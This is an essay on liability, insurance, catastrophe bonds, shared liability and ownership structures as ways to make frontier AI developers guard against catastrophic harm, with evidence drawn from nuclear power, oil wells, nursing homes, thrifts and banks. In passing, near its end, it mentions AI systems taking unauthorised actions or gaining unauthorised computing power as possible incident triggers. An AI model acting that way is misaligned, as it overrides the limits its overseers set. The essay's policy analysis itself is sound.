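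*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that lawmakers require developers of the most advanced models to buy third-party liability insurance for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable. Its customers and suppliers would not be liable, so insurers would not have to cover the same disaster several times.

One advantage of insurance is that a developer would have to pay a premium before anything went wrong, based on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the developer's own optimistic one.

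The effect depends on how much insurance the law requires. Suppose the developer in the worked example had to carry $200 billion of cover, priced to match the risk, and would still lose its whole value in a disaster. The safeguard, which costs $30 billion, would then be worth $13 billion to shareholders instead of $11 billion, because it would also reduce the developer's premiums. Shareholders would not buy it unless the law required about $1.9 trillion of cover. Insurers cannot offer anywhere near that much, and many are now excluding AI from ordinary policies.

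Trout would also cap developers' liability to keep premiums affordable. He mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably make developers less active without making them more careful. He argues that a cap well above what the company could pay need not weaken incentives.

That argument is weaker now that the leading developers are worth far more than $200 billion. If the $1 trillion developer could never owe more than $200 billion, and insurance paid all of it, the company might survive the disaster and keep most of its value. Its shareholders would accept up to a 33% chance of disaster if customers stayed loyal, and the safeguard would be worth only $3 billion to them. The cap would give them less reason to be careful than they have now. Lawmakers could raise the cap above the company's value, but then insurers could not cover it.

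Less activity may also be better for the public. If the company's earnings were the only benefit of the release, a liability rule that made the developer in the worked example cancel it would be working as intended.

Insurers might still reduce the risk by inspecting developers and refusing to cover dangerous practices. Directors' insurers seldom do this, partly because a client can switch to a less demanding insurer. In a later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He finds more potential for insurers to reduce risk overall with catastrophes that harm outsiders than with faulty products, because customers already punish a company whose products hurt them.

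Trout does not expect this to happen by default. Competing insurers may underprice their policies to win business, and none of them wants to pay for safety research that its rivals can use. He therefore recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by the companies it insures). It would insure a few major developers against catastrophes only, and developers could not satisfy the law by using insurance companies they own themselves. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of this market, though he says it did not fund the research.

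### Setting a price without a record

Texas bond sellers had thousands of companies to compare and years of recorded violations. A catastrophe insurer would know much less about AI. If developers had released 20 advanced models without a disaster, that record would do little to show whether the risk per release was 2% or 0.5%. The chance of a clean record would be 67% at a 2% risk and 90% at a 0.5% risk. Yet the difference matters, because the release in the worked example is worthwhile for society at 0.5% but not at 2%.

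Nuclear insurers also have few accidents to learn from, so they send specialised engineers to inspect plants and estimate risk from the ways a reactor could fail. Trout expects AI insurers to do something similar. AI models would be harder to assess than reactors, which change slowly and whose physics engineers understand well. Developers replace their models every few months, and researchers still cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does.

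The cases also differ in the size of the harm. A bond of a few thousand dollars can change the behavior of a company that earns $25,000 a year, and an insurer can easily pay to seal its wells. No available guarantee would come close to covering the harm from an AI catastrophe. The evidence from Texas therefore supports compulsory insurance much more strongly for accidents costing millions or perhaps billions of dollars than for those costing trillions.

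Companies can foresee the cost of cleaning up abandoned wells and toxic waste, so a manager who ignores that cost is choosing to leave it to somebody else. An AI developer might sincerely believe that a catastrophe will never happen, in which case greater liability for it would have little effect. An insurance premium could still influence that developer, who would have to pay it whether or not they believed in the danger.

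### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the American system for paying the victims of a nuclear accident. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every nuclear operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus up to 5% for legal costs. Operators pay this in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims further. In 2024, Congress extended the law until the end of 2065.

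The private insurance has been enough so far, so operators have never had to contribute to the shared layer. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A worse accident could easily exhaust both the insurance and the shared layer. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, although this included dismantling the reactors as well as compensation.

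*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, and Trout calls the American scheme a successful precedent. His evidence is mainly about how insurers behave. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on third-party cover, shares its inspection reports and recommendations with operators. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an operator-owned mutual, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

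This shows that companies can set up a body with real power over them, but it is much weaker evidence that shared liability was the reason. Trout also credits peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. An accident that led the government to close every reactor would cost an operator far more than $158 million per reactor. Because the law has covered commercial reactors from the beginning, researchers have no comparable group without it like the one Boomhower had in Texas.

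The cap also protects some owners from losses they could afford. The largest nuclear operators are worth several times $16 billion, so their shareholders could keep a valuable company while victims went without full compensation. Supporters accept this because they believe private investors would not build reactors without the cap.

Many European countries add public money to private insurance. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country concerned at least €500 million and the member countries together at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). A similar arrangement could help the victims of an AI disaster that crossed borders, though the paper warns of disputes over what would count as an AI incident. Public money compensates victims but gives the developer no reason to be careful unless the government charges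 for it.

### Sharing liability among AI developers

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making AI developers collectively liable for a catastrophe that one of them cannot pay for. He models this on the state funds that American insurers use to cover a failed insurer's customers. Each developer would contribute according to its risk, using a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

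Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and a $20 trillion disaster caused by one would bankrupt them all. Victims could then receive up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. If one developer plans the release in the worked example, its shareholders still expect to gain $78 billion. But the other four developers now expect to lose $20 billion each, or $80 billion in all, so the industry as a whole would have an expected loss of $2 billion from the release.

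The rivals would also have reason to help with precautions. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% would be worth $10 billion to each rival and $11 billion to the developer, or $51 billion in total. The five companies could therefore profitably share the cost of a $30 billion safeguard that none of them would buy alone. Few other proposals would make a payment this large possible using only the companies' own money.

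Rivals would have to reach an agreement before they could pay a developer to be cautious. Each would prefer the others to pay, and all of them would need confidential information about the model. The developer could also threaten a reckless release to get paid for caution. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that developers can agree on safety standards and audits. Nuclear operators, which rarely compete for the same customers, probably found it easier to share information than AI developers would.

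Friedman argues that making rivals share the cost of harm would not lead a company to take more risks. His main reason is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had used up everything it had, so its own shareholders would lose as much as they do now. He adds that rivals would watch a reckless company more closely because they might have to pay for the harm it caused. His argument is convincing as long as the rule does exhaust the responsible company first. Friedman is open to exceptions for a developer close to a safety breakthrough, but every leading developer would probably claim to be close to one.

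His formula also relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than how well it tests its models. A large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one and would save little by testing better. The scheme would also leave out developers in countries that did not join, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the best freely downloadable models.

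Sharing losses among developers might also make a bailout more likely. If one disaster threatened to bankrupt every leading AI company in the country, the government would face great pressure to rescue them. Developers that expected a rescue would have less reason to watch each other. The nuclear scheme avoids this by limiting each operator's contribution to an amount it can survive, but if AI developers' contributions were limited in the same way, they would cover only a small part of a multitrillion-dollar loss.

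### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, proposed a model law in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would change the burden of proof so that victims of a catastrophe would not have to show that the developer had been careless or that its AI model was defective. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months, so many separate deaths in a year might qualify.

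It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of causing such harm. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified it. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. These provisions would stop developers from avoiding liability in some of the ways oil companies did when they sold old wells.

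The bill could make a large difference if developers currently expect to avoid liability in court. In the worked example, raising the chance of being held liable from one in four to certainty would cut the highest risk shareholders accept from 29% to 9.1%. In practice, liability would be less than certain because victims would still have to show which model caused the harm.

But the worked example already assumes strict liability, and its shareholders still choose the release. The institute's summary of the bill lists no requirement to hold insurance or minimum capital. Without one, the bill would work best for disasters that cost more than $1 billion but less than the company is worth. For larger disasters, Shavell's model implies that a negligence rule could encourage more care.

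### Charging for the risk before a disaster

A catastrophe that a developer narrowly avoids would not trigger the institute's bill. Weil's proposal for punitive damages targets such near misses. The records of Texas oil companies offer some indirect support for the proposal, since past violations helped bond sellers identify dangerous operators. But a small leak from a well is the same kind of harm as a large one, whereas an AI system that deceives a few people in a drug trial may reveal much less about its ability to cause a pandemic.

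Weil (2024) adds in *The limits of liability* that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and that victims would struggle to collect damages from a company with few assets where the harm occurred. Treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's judgments could help. Liability also does little to encourage safety research that every developer can copy, which he thinks governments should subsidise. If a government took over the leading developers, the threat of damages would have little effect on the officials in charge.

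Investors could also put a price on the danger in advance. A catastrophe bond pays its buyers high interest in normal years, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them, with the buyers' money held separately to pay claims. The interest each developer pays would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices, so careful developers would pay less.

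The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand interest of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, this could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. To cover the full $20 trillion at the same rates, the developer in the worked example would have to pay at least $2 trillion a year, twice what it is worth.

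A payment of $10 million is also too small to influence a major release. If a bad safety score doubled the payment, the developer would lose another $10 million but save $30 billion by skipping the safeguard. The index could matter more if regulators, lenders or customers began to use it as they use credit ratings.

Investors would need to know exactly when they lose their money. Waiting for a court to rule would be accurate but could leave victims without payment for years. Using a measurable event as the trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would allow faster payment, but the event might not correspond to any real damage. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that the event freezes the money and a court later decides whether to release it. An AI disaster would probably also make AI shares fall, whereas hurricanes rarely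 move the whole stock market, so investors might demand even higher interest or bet against technology shares to protect themselves.

If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, AI Frontiers would take that as a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not trust the index or could not tell what would count as a disaster.

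## Whether ownership and board design changed safety in hazardous industries

Making owners pay for more of the harm has reduced pollution and the number of abandoned oil wells, but an AI developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs many times what it owns. Founders and investors can also change who owns a company or sits on its board without a new law. In several industries, companies with different owners have operated under the same liability rules, so researchers can test whether ownership affects safety.

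### Nuclear plants sold to private operators

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities transferred about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. A regulated utility can generally charge customers enough to cover its costs, so it gains little by cutting costs. The new owners would keep whatever they saved, and some policymakers feared they would spend less on safety. All the reactors still had the same federal safety regulator and the same cap on liability.

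Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the plants that changed hands with changes at the rest. The plants with new owners had fewer malfunctions that disrupted power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity. Safety incidents are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and they are stronger evidence that safety did not get worse than that it improved.

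In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took care because an accident could shut down a plant for a long time. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in almost $1 million a day and costs relatively little to run. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to worry about an idle plant.

The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) published a response. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales do not seem to have caused the decline in safety that policymakers feared.

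None of this research measures the risk of a meltdown, so Hausman had to assume that plants with more small incidents are more likely to have a catastrophe. She warns that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent one, and that her result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. She also thinks the owner of a plant about to close for good might skip repairs. Similarly, a developer whose business is failing has less to lose from a reckless release.

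Inspections by the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations may have limited how much safety differed between owners. Wolak and Taylor partly credit the institute's close monitoring of plants for the nuclear industry's success in managing risk.

An AI developer would have a similar reason to avoid small accidents if a regulator could suspend its models after one. Suspending all of Anthropic's models for 90 days would cost the company roughly three months' revenue, far more than any fine under California's SB 53.

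### Private equity in care homes and other workplaces

A private equity firm buys whole companies with investors' money and, usually, a lot of borrowed money, then tries to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,674 American nursing homes that such firms bought between 2000 and 2017 with other for-profit homes. It used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people.

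Gupta and colleagues estimated that going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or the following 90 days by 11%, or about two extra deaths for every 100 patients. That implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. Because patients tend to choose a home near where they live, the researchers could compare similar patients who went to different homes only because one lived nearer to a home that private equity had bought. A simple comparison of homes before and after a buyout shows a rise in the death rate of only about 2%, but the homes also took healthier patients after a buyout, which hid part of the harm.

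Nursing assistants, who help patients move and keep them clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a buyout. The homes employed more registered nurses, which may be why deaths rose by a smaller percentage among the sickest patients than among healthier ones. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell most at the homes with the most debt and other liabilities, which fits the theory that indebted owners have less to lose.

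The main weakness is that private equity firms choose which homes to buy. Using distance makes the patients comparable, but not the homes. The homes showed no sign of getting worse before the buyouts, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline. Gupta and colleagues also cite studies that are more favorable to private equity. One study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of declining quality, and two others found that private equity homes did as well as other homes or better during the COVID-19 pandemic.

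Private equity, by contrast, seems to have made workers safer. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, matched 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 to government records of injuries at their sites. They compared these sites with others of similar size in the same industries. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% between the four years before a buyout and the four years after it.

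Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, which makes it less likely that managers simply reported fewer injuries without preventing any. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that companies monitored their operations more closely after a buyout, and that some set out to reduce injuries. The improvement was smaller where the buyout left more debt, although this estimate is less precise.

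Leaving the stock market may also have reduced injuries. In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) found that injuries did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. They suspect that listed companies neglect safety to meet short-term profit targets. If so, Anthropic's listing could make it less careful, although its founders hold enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders. But private companies differ from listed ones in many other ways that could explain the result. The recorded injuries are also mostly minor or moderate ones such as sprains, cuts and broken bones, so the results are weak evidence about explosions.

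### Savings banks without shareholders

Thrifts are American savings banks that mainly make home loans. Some belong to shareholders, while others, called mutuals, nominally belong to their depositors. When a thrift fails, government deposit insurance covers much of the loss, so thrifts are a good test of whether owners take risks at outsiders' expense.

*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that profits varied more at shareholder-owned thrifts than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership tended to buy riskier assets afterward. *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) followed two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One converted, took more risk and eventually failed, but still paid significant sums to its controlling shareholders.

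The difference appeared again in the 2008 financial crisis. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) covers 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts that operated under the same regulations. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3% of the mutuals failed, compared with 11.5% of the thrifts with shareholders. Some of this gap reflects differences in earnings, capital, loans and local economic conditions. After adjusting for these, the study estimates that an otherwise average thrift's chance of failure would rise from about 2.5% to 4.4% if all the mutuals had shareholders.

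The adjusted figure may understate the effect of ownership because it controls for each thrift's lending to property developers, which was one of the main ways thrifts took risk. Among thrifts under one federal supervisor, 55 with shareholders but only three mutuals had more than a fifth of their assets in such loans. Of the 55, 16 failed.

A mutual's managers own no shares that would rise if a gamble paid off, but they lose their jobs if the thrift fails. This can make them careful even if they care nothing about the public. Depositors can rarely remove them, so they may also overpay themselves or run the thrift badly, and nobody can easily take over the thrift to fix it. Anthropic's trustees also own no shares, but the founders and employees who run the company do.

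The evidence from conversions from mutual to shareholder ownership is mixed. Jahera (2006) found no significant change in thrifts' finances after they converted. Managers also choose whether to convert, and those who already want to take more risk have more reason to do so.

A leading AI developer could hardly operate as a mutual, because it needs outside investors and mutuals traditionally could raise capital only by keeping their profits. Since 1987, American thrifts have been able to sell a minority stake to outside investors while a mutual holding company keeps control. Companies owned by foundations often have a similar arrangement.

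### Companies owned by foundations

In 2016 the Novo Nordisk Foundation owned 24.9% of the shares in Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, but held 75.1% of the votes (Medical Xpress, 2016). The OpenAI Foundation likewise controls OpenAI with a minority of the shares. Foundations also control companies such as the brewer Carlsberg and the German engineering company Bosch. Denmark has enough foundation-controlled companies for statistical studies.

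*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less than others. Equity funded an average of 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies. Foundation-owned companies also replaced managers less often, after adjusting for the number of managers. About 30% of them survived more than 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies.

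The survival figures exaggerate the benefit of foundation ownership. A founder typically hands a company to a foundation when it is about 30 years old, so the foundation-owned group leaves out companies that fail before then. But even among companies that reached that age, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones disappeared by age 60, compared with 80% of the others. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped fund the research project, though they guaranteed the researchers scientific freedom.

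Low debt should make owners less willing to gamble, but an owner can protect its company's survival without protecting outsiders. An industrial foundation usually exists mainly to preserve its company. In the worked example, a foundation that cared only about survival would refuse a release with a 2% chance of destroying the developer, however much the release might earn. It would approve the same release if holding back raised the chance of bankruptcy by 5 percentage points. In both cases, it would ignore the $20 trillion of harm to outsiders. OpenAI's foundation has a broader mission, so the Danish results may understate what it would do for the public.

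Research on environmental and social ratings comes closer to measuring harm to outsiders. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) compares listed companies between 2003 and 2020 and reports that those owned by foundations had higher ratings than others of similar size in the same industry. The result seems to depend on the comparison group, because an earlier version of the paper reported that foundation-owned companies did better than family companies but only no worse than investor-owned ones. The ratings also rely partly on what companies disclose about their policies, and a company with excellent emissions policies can still run a dangerous plant.

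### Boards and executives at banks in 2008

Investors often want directors who are independent of management and answer to shareholders. Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz tested whether such boards helped banks in the financial crisis. Their sample was 164 banks in 31 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets (Stulz 2012). They measured how the banks' shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008.

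*The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012) reports that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis and were no less risky before it. These banks also cut their lending more, which hurt borrowers. Their boards may have been following shareholders' wishes when they approved risks that looked profitable in 2006. This fits the worked example, in which shareholders also want a release that is bad for everyone else.

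But the study measures losses to shareholders rather than to the public, and banks with different boards may also have had different businesses. It also shows that dangerous companies are hard to identify in advance. The banks that came through the crisis better had looked no safer in 2006 on some conventional measures, and their share prices had been more volatile for reasons specific to each bank. But their ratio of tangible equity to assets was about 50% higher.

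*Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' incentives were closer to shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. Chief executives did not sell their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they suffered very large losses. Many presumably believed their banks were safe. This weakens the argument that founders' wealth will keep AI developers careful, because having a fortune at stake gives people little reason to avoid a danger they do not see.

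Banks whose chief executives received more of their pay in options or cash bonuses did not do worse either. That counts against the idea that options make managers reckless, at least at large banks. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe the opposing view, that pay encouraged bank executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. An executive who lost a large sum in 2008 could still have made money overall if she had sold enough shares and collected enough bonuses in earlier years.

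None of these studies tests the effect of board safety committees or directors with technical expertise, the board designs most relevant to AI developers. Individual disasters do not show whether safety committees work. Massey had a board committee that reported on safety before its mine exploded, while Boeing allegedly had none before its planes crashed. Companies often create these committees after an accident or because their work is dangerous, so comparing companies with and without them could make the committees look harmful even if they help.

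### Why the results differ

Owners who focus on profit seem to improve safety when an accident would soon cost them money. A reactor that shuts down earns nothing, and an injury may lead to fines and lost work. Cohn and colleagues also found that private equity firms were more likely to take a company public, usually their most profitable exit, when its injury rate had fallen further.

A nursing home loses much less when it gives poor care. Government programs provide about three-quarters of the average home's revenue, patients tend to go to the nearest home, and many are too ill to judge their care. After buyouts, quality fell most at homes that depended heavily on Medicare. Thrifts could also gamble without losing depositors, because the government insured their deposits.

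Regulators could see problems in all these industries, so visibility alone cannot explain the results. Nursing homes even have public star ratings, but families respond to them weakly or not at all. The nuclear regulator could close a plant, so its inspections affected the owner's profits.

An AI developer faces both kinds of incentive at once. Suppose outages and data leaks cost the developer in the worked example $5 billion a year in lost business. Profit-minded owners would spend $3 billion a year to prevent them but would still refuse the $30 billion safeguard against catastrophe. The company could therefore have an excellent record on everyday problems while taking far too much risk of a disaster, and researchers who studied only that record would wrongly conclude that its owners were careful.

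Careful founders may also be more likely to choose foundation ownership. Suppose half of all founders run companies with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the other half run companies with a 3% chance, and ownership makes no difference to these risks. If 80% of the careful founders and 20% of the others give their companies to foundations, the foundation-owned companies will have an annual accident rate of 1.4%, compared with 2.6% for the rest. A researcher comparing the two groups might wrongly conclude that foundation ownership nearly halves the risk.

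This problem affects the nuclear study least, because changes in electricity regulation prompted the sales. It affects the research on foundations most. Thomsen and colleagues say founders very likely choose foundation ownership partly because it suits companies that already plan for the long term, and they advise against forcing the form on every company.

OpenAI and Anthropic also chose their structures, so any unusual caution at either company could come from its founders rather than its structure. But a structure can still be useful if it preserves the founders' caution after they leave or change their minds. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's, for example, were still acting on their idea of the founders' mission two decades after the company's sale. Testing whether a structure preserves caution would mean following companies through changes of leadership, and neither AI developer has gone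 through one that lasted.

### What a study of AI developers would need

Researchers cannot compare AI developers by the number of catastrophes they have caused, so a study would have to count possible precursors, such as models taking unauthorised actions, safeguards failing when outsiders attack them, and releases going ahead with unfinished tests. Researchers would need to adjust for how capable and widely used each model is. They would also need reason to think that these events predict a catastrophe, which is harder to establish for AI than for a reactor.

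The data should not come only from the developers, because a company that monitors its models closely will report more incidents than one that doesn't. Surprise inspections helped with a similar problem in the workplace study, and an outside body could help here by running identical tests on every developer's models.

Decisions that cost money would be more informative than incident counts. A researcher would want to know how often the safety team asked for a delay, how much the delay was expected to cost, and whether the board agreed. Public records show only some of the delays and very few of the refusals. For example, outsiders know that OpenAI's safety committee has requested delays, but not how many releases it considered.

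A study could check whether AI companies changed their testing or release decisions, relative to competitors, after changes in their ownership or control. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024, OpenAI removed its profit caps in October 2025, and Anthropic's trust gained the right in February 2026 to elect a majority of the board. The effects of these changes would be hard to isolate, because models were improving quickly throughout this period and California's safety law took effect in the middle of it.

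There are also too few leading developers for ordinary statistical tests. Suppose a researcher ranks six of them by safety, and the two with mission guardians come first and second. If guardians made no difference, this would still happen one time in 15 (6.7%), which is above the 5% threshold researchers commonly use. Following the same companies for many years would provide more data, but repeated decisions by one company are not independent evidence.

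No one appears to have published a study of this kind. Not For Private Gain's review checks OpenAI against its own promises, which is useful for enforcing them but cannot show how the company would have behaved under different owners. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could make comparison easier if auditors measure the same things at every developer and publish the results.
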